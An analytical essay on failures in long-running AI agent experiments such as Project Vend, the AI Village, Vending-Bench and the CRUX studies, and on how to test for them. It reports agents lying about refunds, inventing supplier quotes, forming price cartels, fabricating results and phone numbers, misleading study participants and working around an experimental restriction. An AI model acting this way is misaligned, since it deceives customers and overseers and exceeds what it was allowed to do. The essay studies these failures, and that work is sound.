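One episode from Project Vend had a precedent in short tests. In the project's second phase, Anthropic added another AI agent as Claudius's chief executive, and the two sometimes drifted overnight from business into messages about "eternal transcendence". Months earlier, in the system card for Claude 4 (the safety report published with the models), Anthropic had described a "spiritual bliss" state that copies of Claude tended to reach in conversations with each other lasting dozens of turns.

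A careful reader of the system card could have predicted that two Claude agents left to exchange messages all night might do the same. The episode therefore looks new on the symptom test but not on the predictability test. The short test was useful for this prediction because it put two copies of the model in conversation, as the shop later did. Tests in which one model answered one customer would have been much less useful.

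In experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, by contrast, tests of one agent gave the wrong forecast. Teams of coding agents built programs that missed more sepsis patients than those built by a single agent using the same model. To find out why, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it.

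Failures to do these things accounted for much of the extra unsafe behaviour. A single agent has nobody else to leave the problem to, so a test of one agent can't reveal this diffusion of responsibility, however long the test runs. In the sepsis task, combining a safety lead with a written specification closed the gap. Having agents review each other's work for safety did not, nor did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system.

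A short test of the whole team would have exposed the problem, because the experiment was itself such a test. But the result might not have applied to other work, because the gap for Claude Mythos Preview varied so widely between tasks.

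## Whether the failures fade as models and tools improve

Models have improved greatly since the Claudius experiment, so researchers can now begin to apply the remedy test. If known weaknesses caused the failures, repairing those weaknesses should make the failures disappear. The failures should also be less common in models where the weaknesses are milder. For example, a model that hallucinates less should invent fewer long stories, and one that follows instructions better should abandon fewer goals. If a failure stays just as common after its supposed cause has become milder, it probably has another cause.

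To run this test properly, researchers need to measure each model's weakness in short tests and its failure in long runs. The short-test results are easy to get, but most of the evidence on long runs comes from a handful of businesses and Village agents that changed in many ways at once.

### The shop's second phase

When Anthropic reported on the second phase of Project Vend in December 2025, Claudius had moved from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. It had customer records, a stock list that always showed what it had paid for each item, and a web browser for comparing suppliers. It could also collect payment before ordering and set itself reminders. Anthropic prompted it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, and a third, Clothius, designed and sold custom merchandise.

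The business expanded to New York and London, and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. After Seymour arrived as chief executive, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, each of which gave up the whole price of a sale. It approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Some of the eagerness to please that Anthropic had blamed for many of the early losses had only changed form, and Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of Seymour.

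Anthropic counts the forced checks among the most effective changes. They raised prices and lengthened waits, but Claudius could keep its promises more often. Firmer prompts reduced the unwise discounts and stopped the overnight chats about "eternal transcendence". Seymour was less useful as a supervisor because it ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

Claudius also remained easy to fool. It and Seymour were ready to lock in a price for a January onion delivery until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the pay was below California's minimum wage. During a vote on what to name the chief executive, it believed an employee's unsupported claim about how a whole department had voted. It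 then announced that a staff member named Mihir had been elected chief executive.

Nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Anthropic altered the model, the tools, the instructions and the staff over the same months, and it concedes that there was no clean break between the two phases. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so part of the fall in discounts may reflect fewer requests. Anthropic would have needed 32 shops, one for each combination, to separate the effects of five changes and their interactions. It later let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test both setups, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that they manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock.

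Anthropic's account of the second phase doesn't mention the agent claiming to be human again. This is only weak evidence that the problem was fixed, because the first phase had just one such episode and Anthropic never found out what triggered it. An agent with a 10% chance of such an episode each month would have a 53% chance of going six months without one.

### Early and late models in the AI Village

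The AI Village allows a more direct comparison because it ran old and new models on the same kinds of goal. AI Village reports that o3 regularly abandoned its goals to work on spreadsheets and invented resources such as a phone and a budget, while GPT-5.2 had done neither. Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave up, but Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks and expressed no distress. In the chess tournament, Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches, compared with 8 for Sonnet 3.7.

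The team also writes that agents in early 2025 often fabricated information, got stuck or became distracted within "a few minutes to hours". That supports the reductive view, because a failure that appears within minutes doesn't depend on a month of notes.

Because the Village runs only one copy of each model, o3's persistent focus on spreadsheets could have come from either the model or its notes. The newer agents had also had less time to go wrong. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so by the end of that year it had spent at most a few weeks in the Village, while o3 had been there for months. A habit that builds up as an agent repeatedly rewrites its notes might not have appeared yet.

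The setting also changed. By the time the newer models arrived, the organisers had closed the chat to human visitors, and after the false emails to charities they told agents not to send unsolicited messages. A newer agent might send fewer false emails only because it sends fewer emails. A fairer test would give GPT-5.2 the memory that o3 had at the start of the games week, and give a fresh copy of o3 an empty memory. If GPT-5.2 went looking for the environment matrix, that would mean the memory mattered more than the model.

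Progress was also uneven. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were new models when they spread false claims about Heifer International, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote only a few emails about the puzzle game and kept them truthful. Gemini 3 Pro showed no despair, but when its goal was an empty inbox, it archived every email at once.

### From abandoned goals to misconduct

Andon Labs has since made its simulated business harder. Vending-Bench 2 covers a full simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that collects benchmark results. Each model runs the business five times, and its score is its average final balance. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000, but the best models earn only a small fraction of that.

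In a talk in mid-2026, Petersson ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 second and GPT-5.5 third. Two newer Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, did worse than Opus 4.7. He linked Opus 4.8's drop to Anthropic's decision to remove some training in business skills. If he is right, a newer model can do worse on a long run even when none of the four known weaknesses has worsened.

Memory may also have contributed. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that at its highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 and needed more than twice as many compactions. In Sinha and colleagues' sums, reasoning protected models from their own earlier errors. But in a year-long simulation it also fills the context window sooner, and each extra compaction could lose an instruction.

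The misconduct Andon Labs reports in 2026 is almost the opposite of goal abandonment. Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often. Much of this improvement disappeared with the next model, Fable 5. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the model lied to a supplier about a cheaper rival offer and planned to make a competitor dependent on it. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

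Claude Opus 5 later competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented quotes from competing suppliers and broke 11 truces with its rivals, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Over six runs, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund emails because there was no clear penalty. The published accounts disagree about whether Opus 5 did best with these tactics. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives it the highest average balance, $11,182, but TechRepublic names GPT-5.6 Sol as the winner.

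Claude 3.5 Sonnet closed a business that still had money in the bank, whereas Opus 5 pursued profit so hard that it cheated its customers. The four known weaknesses don't explain Opus 5's behavior well. An agent that makes up a quote to get a better price knows the quote is false, so this is deliberate fabrication, like the cases the Village team found in its agents' reasoning. The lie also doesn't require a long run, since an agent can tell it in its first email to a supplier.

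A simulation may exaggerate the problem. Petersson describes a run in which Fable considered withholding a refund for a faulty item because the customer was simulated and nobody could be harmed. Gemini 3 Pro wrongly believed the real Village was a simulation, but Fable was right about Vending-Bench and might treat a real customer differently.

### Luna's store

Petersson says that agents struggled at first to run real vending machines but could do it about six months later. He says the work eventually seemed too easy, so Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses. Harder tasks make failures difficult to compare over time, because the number of failures may stay the same even as the agents' weaknesses shrink.

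One of these businesses is Andon Market, a San Francisco store that an agent named Luna has run since April 2026. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) explains that Andon Labs gave Luna a $100,000 budget, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open a shop that would make money. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff, although Andon Labs is their legal employer. By September the $100,000 was down to $60,000, according to an SFGate article that Slashdot quotes.

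In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written an attendance policy months earlier but then lost track of it. The handbook called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, but Luna recorded only 6 of the 17, according to TechFeed's summary of a report by The Decoder. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* quotes the company's admission that Luna "needed a nudge from us".

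Luna could apply the policy once somebody told it to look, so the text was still in storage, but Luna didn't check it unprompted. TechFeed reports that Andon Labs considers this typical of current agents, which follow direct instructions but are poor at retaining knowledge over long periods and acting on their own initiative. Long-context degradation is a poor explanation if the policy was outside the context window, and so is weak instruction following, since no instruction to check the policy was in view. A short test could put a handbook in an agent's storage, report a late employee and see whether the agent looks for the rule. But to match Luna's situation, the tester would have to store the handbook among months of other notes.

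Luna had been issuing warnings and arranging extra training for months, so it may have been too lenient as well as forgetful. Andon Labs reminded Luna of the rules and asked it to reconsider the worker at the same time, so the episode doesn't show how much each contributed. It's also unclear which model was responsible, because Stan names Claude Sonnet 4.6 and TechFeed names Opus 4.8.

Luna also invents things, but it quickly corrected at least one of its inventions. According to Moneywise, Luna told NBC in a telephone interview why it stocked a particular brand of tea, although the store doesn't sell tea. Within minutes of hanging up, it emailed a correction, writing "I don't know why I said that." Claudius had defended its invented conversation with Sarah through a whole night, although in that case people were arguing with it.

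In a smaller mistake, Luna repeatedly takes an electrical cover in photographs of the shop floor for a loose coaster and asks a clerk to remove it, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted on Slashdot. Any short test with the same photograph might reveal this vision error, but a person would have made a note after the first time to avoid repeating it.

Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, where the agent mostly makes mistakes of practical judgement. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Petersson adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ran the café at first, gave a customer a 99% discount. Its replacement, GPT-5.5, was much harder to manipulate, but it refused an influencer's offer of publicity in return for something free, which Petersson thought might have been worth accepting. GPT-5.5 also defended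 the café's opening hours by arguing that there were no sales outside them, although the café had never been open at any other time. The café seemed to do better under GPT-5.5, but Gemini had run it during the unusual weeks of publicity after the launch.

### The three failures in 2026

All three failures persisted after the models of early 2025, though not always in the same form. In the best-documented identity mistakes of 2026, agents were confused about which messages they had written, rather than about having a body. Flux mistook its own posts for a twin's in February, and Claude Opus 4.5 disowned messages it had sent in August. The second case also led to an invented narrative, as several agents came to believe there was an impersonator and drafted a post about it.

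Goal abandonment has changed the most. The severe relapse of 2026 was by Gemini 2.5 Pro, by then an old model with a long memory of apparent bugs. GPT-5.4 was more mildly distracted during the fundraiser, when it kept searching the Village's history. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, earlier models sometimes mistook a user's steering message for a new goal and lost track of the original request, and GPT-6 Astra keeps better track of both. OpenAI has an interest in that comparison favouring its newer model. The mistake it describes is also the opposite of o3's, which carried on with an old task after the organisers had set a new one.

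Other problems have become more prominent, including fraud in the simulated businesses and excessive refusal in the café. Agents now do different work and researchers look for different things, so these problems haven't simply replaced the old ones. The strongest models of December 2026 (GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2) are newer than every model in these episodes, so the episodes provide no direct evidence about them.

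### Hallucination rates and long runs

A short hallucination test can measure how often a model guesses when it doesn't know an answer. The share of all its answers that are false also depends on how often it knows the answer. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 60% of the rest makes six false statements. If it answered only 50 correctly and guessed at the same rate, it would make 30.

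A test of this kind covers facts about the outside world, but Claudius and o3 invented conversations and files of their own. A model may make few errors of one kind and still make many of the other.

Comparing models with very different hallucination rates could still be useful. Researchers could give a model that often guesses and one that rarely does the same goal, scaffold and empty notes, run each model thirty times, and count the false stories that lasted. If hallucination is the main cause, the model that guesses more should produce many more of these stories. If the counts were similar, something else would have to explain them. The same runs could show whether identity confusion follows the hallucination rate, as the reductive account of Claudius implies. Displacement probably shouldn't follow it, because o3 could neglect its goal without stating anything false.

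Even a large difference would not prove the case, since two models usually differ in much more than how often they guess. A cleaner test would vary the guessing within one model, for instance by training one copy to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information and leaving another copy unchanged. Researchers should also count separately how often a model starts a false story and how often it continues one, because a model that guesses less might start few false stories but be just as slow to drop them.

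Neither Vending-Bench nor the Village provides this comparison, because Vending-Bench ranks models by money and the Village has one copy of each. Andon Labs has come closer with a method that copies an agent's real history up to a chosen moment and continues it in simulation. Petersson describes a radio station where Gemini had agreed to play a song closely associated with Nazi marching. The team replayed that request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. The history was the same each time, so the differences came from the models. But the experiment tested a single decision about a harmful request, so it is weak evidence about which models invent stories or how long the stories last.

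### Why a cured failure may still have been distinct

A lasting false story needs both an initial false statement and a process that preserves it. If the better model produced no lasting false stories in the thirty runs, that might be only because it didn't make the initial false statements. The result therefore wouldn't show that the stories had been just hallucination.

If an old model starts a false story in 20% of runs and half of these stories last, lasting stories appear in 10% of runs. If a new model starts one in only 1% of runs and half still last, the figure falls to 0.5%, and a set of twenty runs would have about a 90% chance of containing no lasting story. The failure would seem to be gone, even though a false story, once started, would be as likely to last as before.

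In experiments by Yu and colleagues on false beliefs and by Menon and colleagues on goal drift, newer models rarely made the first mistake themselves, but some still adopted mistakes from other agents.

A better model can also remove a failure that is distinct from known weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work too early as its context window filled, and this tendency was gone in Opus 4.5. Its disappearance doesn't show that it was a kind of hallucination or sycophancy. Developers now train models on long tasks, so they may fix a problem specific to long runs without identifying it.

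The opposite inference, that a failure is new because it persists in newer models, is just as risky. If a new model made up a mailing list, it might still be prone to guessing when it doesn't know something. A persistent failure is evidence of a separate cause only if the suspected weakness has been fixed.

Researchers could get around much of this by supplying the first mistake themselves. They could give a current model o3's message about the 93 contacts, Sonnet 3.7's empty file and a few notes from colleagues who believed in both, then count how many steps the model took to conclude that the list had never existed. If a model that rarely hallucinates still searched for days, that would show that the Village's problem can persist even when the hallucinations that started it become rare.

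## What the answer means for open-world experiments

Researchers could test a newer model on o3's 93 imaginary contacts only because someone had watched o3 invent them. But watching agents takes a lot of money and time. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) allowed each agent $3,000 of model use and six days of running time. Reading the logs took over a hundred hours, according to their essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Whether such a trial is worth the money and time depends partly on whether the failures it finds have new causes, are old weaknesses in new combinations, or are old and predictable.

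### Three answers and their consequences

Some failures may have causes that develop only during a run, so discovering them requires letting an agent run for a long time. For example, when Claude Opus 4.5 disowned its own messages, the likely cause was a gap that its summaries had left in its notes.

The run doesn't have to take place in the open world, though. Agents declared closures in Vending-Bench, which is a simulation. A real setting is necessary only when a failure's cause includes something that a simulation's designers would leave out, such as a stranger breaking into a colleague's account. Even then, once researchers understand the cause, they can usually build it into a shorter test.

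If the failures are old weaknesses in new combinations, testing for them is hard because there are too many combinations. A tester who lists 20 conditions, such as a vague instruction, a missing tool or a trusting colleague, has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to try. An open-world experiment covers only a few of these combinations, but they are ones that arise when an agent runs a shop or a campaign.

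Such an experiment also shows how much harm a combination of weaknesses does. For example, the Village agents hallucinated endorsements, but these reached few people because the agents had also hallucinated most of the addresses they wrote to. Nobody could have predicted this from the models' hallucination rates alone, and agents that looked up real addresses would have misled far more people with the same claims.

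If the failures are old and predictable, smaller tests can find them. For instance, having a model write ten promotional emails would probably show whether it exaggerates. A month-long trial would then mostly confirm what the tester already knew, though it could still show whether recipients believed the emails.

### Foreseeable failures that nobody foresaw

Open-world experiments can be worth the money even if the failures they find are of known kinds. Before the Patriot missile failure, specialists already knew about the timing error that caused it. A report from the field that crews were leaving the system running for long periods would have added no new category of failure, but it could have saved lives.

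Two more incidents support the AI Village team's view that even a foreseeable failure can take an unexpected form or do unexpected harm. When the agents recruited people for an experiment, the organisers had to stop the agents from misleading participants about payment and ethics board approval. When the goal was to perform acts of kindness, the agents sent unsolicited thank-you emails, which some recipients regarded as spam.

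Anyone who knows that models hallucinate could have foreseen, at least in general terms, the false assurances to participants. But a thank-you email can annoy its recipient even if everything in it is true, and the agents would probably have got full marks on a short test of instruction following. The organisers could have banned unsolicited messages on the first day, but did so only after these incidents.

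However, one trial is a poor measure of severity, because the same agents might have done far more harm or none at all on another run. Asking a few experienced people to predict what could go wrong is also much cheaper than running agents for weeks. A fair assessment of open-world experiments should therefore compare them with good forecasts as well as short tests.

### An app with two errors

Kapoor and colleagues run open-world experiments under the name CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). They argue that scores on benchmarks, which are large sets of automatically graded tasks, can mislead. A score may overstate a model's ability because developers can train it for any task that is precise enough to grade, or understate it because an agent can fail over an incidental obstacle such as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps programs out of websites. They also claim that open-world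 evaluations reveal what automatic grading misses and give early warning of abilities that may soon be widespread.

It also acknowledges that these evaluations can't rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than two agents do. Experts have to judge the results, and when humans help the agent, it is hard to tell what it achieved by itself. The internet changes too, so nobody can repeat a trial under the same conditions a year later. Even someone who reads the logs carefully may miss important behaviour.

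For their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent ran on OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6. In about 45 minutes it wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app, which Apple approved ten days later. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app accounted for $25, and the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. The group singled out two errors. The agent couldn't find the login details the team had given it, and it put an invented phone number on a form.

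After asking for help, the agent found an access key in the hidden folder where such keys belong and carried on without logging in. Kapoor and colleagues call this a memory-management issue, meaning that the agent had lost track of what it had and where. Calling the error "forgetting" suggests that the information was gone and that a larger memory would help, but the key was still on the computer. A list of where things were might have prevented the error, while a larger context window might not have.

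"Hallucination" fits the phone number even less well. The agent used a number reserved for fiction, which suggests it was filling a gap rather than misremembering a fact. It could have asked for the real number, as it did for the login details. Kapoor and colleagues had told it that they were evaluating it and would count unnecessary requests for help, which they suspect encouraged it to invent a number.

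A researcher could easily test that suspicion by giving agents a form with one missing detail, telling half of them that asking for help counts against them, and comparing how often each group invents the detail. The test could be short, since the agent filled in Apple's forms within its first hour. A tester told only that the agent had "hallucinated" would be more likely to check what the model knew than whether its instructions discouraged asking for help.

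The run also revealed weaknesses in the checks around the agent. Apple approved the app despite the false number. The team checked on the agent every day but found the number only when they later reviewed the logs. Testing the model alone could not have shown that both Apple's review and the team's daily checks would miss the number.

However, CRUX mainly measures the upper limit of what agents can do rather than looking for failures, so its researchers help an agent past incidental obstacles that might otherwise have exposed a weakness. They also tell the agent about the evaluation, reasoning that completing the task demonstrates the ability either way. This is a problem for anyone studying failures, because an agent may behave differently when told it is being evaluated. The published app shows that an ability exists, and Claudius's blazer shows that a failure does, but nobody can infer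 from either how often it would happen again.

### Forecasts from before the run

After its incidents had happened, the AI Village team judged that they had been foreseeable. The second CRUX study is a better test of foresight because it collected predictions before the runs. Twelve collaborators who knew the scaffold, but not the research questions the agents would get, predicted what would go wrong. Kirgis and colleagues then gave two agents, both running on Claude Opus 4.8, the research questions of two unpublished papers about AI. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed what the agents wrote and rejected both attempts.

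| Predicted failure | Respondents who expected it | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 | Both agents took them |
| A loop of errors the agent couldn't resolve | 9 of 11 | The agents overcame every obstacle except one bug in OpenClaw |
| Selective reporting of results | 7 of 11 | No evidence of it |
| Obvious misformatting | 7 of 11 | Both papers broke the page limit |
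| Misreporting of an experiment | 4 of 11 | Helper agents misreported or hallucinated results five times |

Most respondents were right about the shortcuts and the formatting but wrong about the error loops and the selective reporting. Their knowledge of familiar weaknesses led them to expect some failures that didn't occur. Both agents also left most of their budgets unspent, which wasn't on the questionnaire's list of possible events.

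The misreported results show why the severity of a failure is hard to predict even when the failure is familiar. The main agent had instructions to double-check its helpers' work, and it caught all five errors before they reached the paper. Without that check, the same hallucinations could have been published as findings.

The labels here were as loose as those for the app. Kirgis and colleagues list "poor resource awareness" among the agents' failures. When they repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, the agent spent its whole budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. The label covers both this agent, which spent too quickly, and the earlier ones, which spent too little, but an operator would need opposite remedies for them. The team changed both the model and the scaffold, so it's unclear which made the difference.

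The researchers also disagree about why the agents stuck to unpromising ideas, even though they had the complete logs. Some blame a lack of creativity, some blame poor judgement, and others think the agents became locked into their early conclusions.

### How much a small trial can find

Two runs without selective reporting are weak evidence that it is rare. Even if it happened in half of all such runs, two runs would both be free of it a quarter of the time.

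The same problem affects longer trials. Suppose that a failure has a 2% chance of occurring in each week that an agent works, independently of other weeks. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* agent-weeks is:

P = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

One agent running a shop for a month provides four agent-weeks, so the chance is about 8%. With 150 agent-weeks it rises to about 95%. If reviewers notice only half of the failures in the logs, the chances fall to about 4% and 78%.

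This calculation applies to both old and new failures, because it depends only on how often they happen. But it assumes that a failure is equally likely in any week an agent runs. If a failure appears only after an agent has spent months rewriting its notes, 150 new agents running for a week each would never show it. The AI Village's 27 agents accumulate 150 agent-weeks in less than six weeks, but they share a chat, so a single false story can affect many of them at once.

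A small trial will still usually reveal a failure. If 50 different failures each have a 2% chance of occurring per agent-week, a trial of four agent-weeks has about a 98% chance of revealing at least one and will reveal about four on average. A second trial of the same length would also reveal about four, but the two trials would probably have none in common. This may partly explain why every open-world experiment seems to report different strange failures.

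A month without failures is poor evidence that an agent is safe. Even a failure with a 50% chance of occurring each week would be absent from about 6% of four-week experiments. One failure also isn't enough to establish the failure rate. If an agent fails in one week out of four, the true weekly rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 80%.

### From one case to a controlled test

A sceptic can make a strong case against these experiments. Each is usually a single run with nothing to compare it to, and the people who describe it have a strong incentive to pick memorable episodes, such as a program claiming to wear a blazer, over duller ones, such as a program setting its prices slightly too low.

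A failure may also come from the software around the model. Paul, the assistant that seemed to lose its identity after a series of automatic messages, had a scaffold that dropped part of its prompt. *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (2026) also warns that faults in the surrounding software can be mistaken for faults in the model. The study tested agents in a working science gateway, a website through which scientists use shared computing tools, and found that even a controlled comparison can mislead. One effect looked statistically significant, but agents had found ways around a restriction that was part of the experiment. The effect disappeared when the researchers enforced the restriction where the agents couldn't interfere.

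The best reply to the sceptic is that one case can prompt a good experiment, even though it can't establish a rate or a cause. Shapira and colleagues say their method is suited to finding "unknown unknowns", the failures that nobody would think to test for. Once somebody has seen such a failure, researchers know what to test for.

That knowledge can save a lot of time. Suppose a failure occurs in 2% of agent-weeks, but in 30% of replays that start just before the agent goes wrong. Ten replays would have about a 97% chance of reproducing it, while an open-world experiment would need about 177 agent-weeks for the same chance.

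Several observations have already led to controlled tests, including the Village's games contest without the group chat and Fraile Navarro's experiments on Paul. The Village team has also given some of the Village's goals to a single agent, and reports that one agent is typically about as effective as the whole group, which would be hard to guess from the agents' busy conversations. No one has yet run a similar test on Claudius's claim to be human.

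In pilot runs by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents settled on an idea too early, so the team added a rule that agents must explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a helper agent judged that they had done enough. In the main runs, one agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The failure was familiar, but the main runs showed that an explicit rule with an exception wasn't enough to fix it.

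Observations from real use can also feed larger studies. *OpenClawBench* (2026) turns records of real agent sessions into labelled examples for testing whether a monitoring tool notices that an agent has gone wrong and identifies where. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) draws on a search of more than 25,000 Reddit posts and 358 security reports about OpenClaw, and analyses 342 of them in detail. The problems matched a standard list of software weaknesses, but became specific to agents when memory, tools and autonomous action interacted. This supports the view that the failures are new combinations of known weaknesses. Users' complaints are also an easy way to find such combinations because they draw on far more agent-weeks than any experiment could, though users report only what they notice.

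Larger studies can measure how often agents fail in particular ways, which a handful of runs can't. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) analyses 800 runs, in which eight combinations of model and scaffold attempted 100 research tasks. All eight shared the main kinds of failure, but they differed substantially in how often they fabricated things. The CRUX runs could reveal kinds of failure like these, but there were far too few runs to compare the rates.

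CRUX publishes many of its logs so that others can check its conclusions. *Transect* (2026) has already re-examined one of the research runs to see where the agent used its computing time and how its helpers coordinated. But re-examining a log doesn't produce another run. To replay a failure, researchers need the exact context the agent had before it went wrong, along with its files and the same version of the model. Groups that run open-world experiments could make later tests much easier by saving the context and files at regular intervals, since no one knows in advance which moment will matter.
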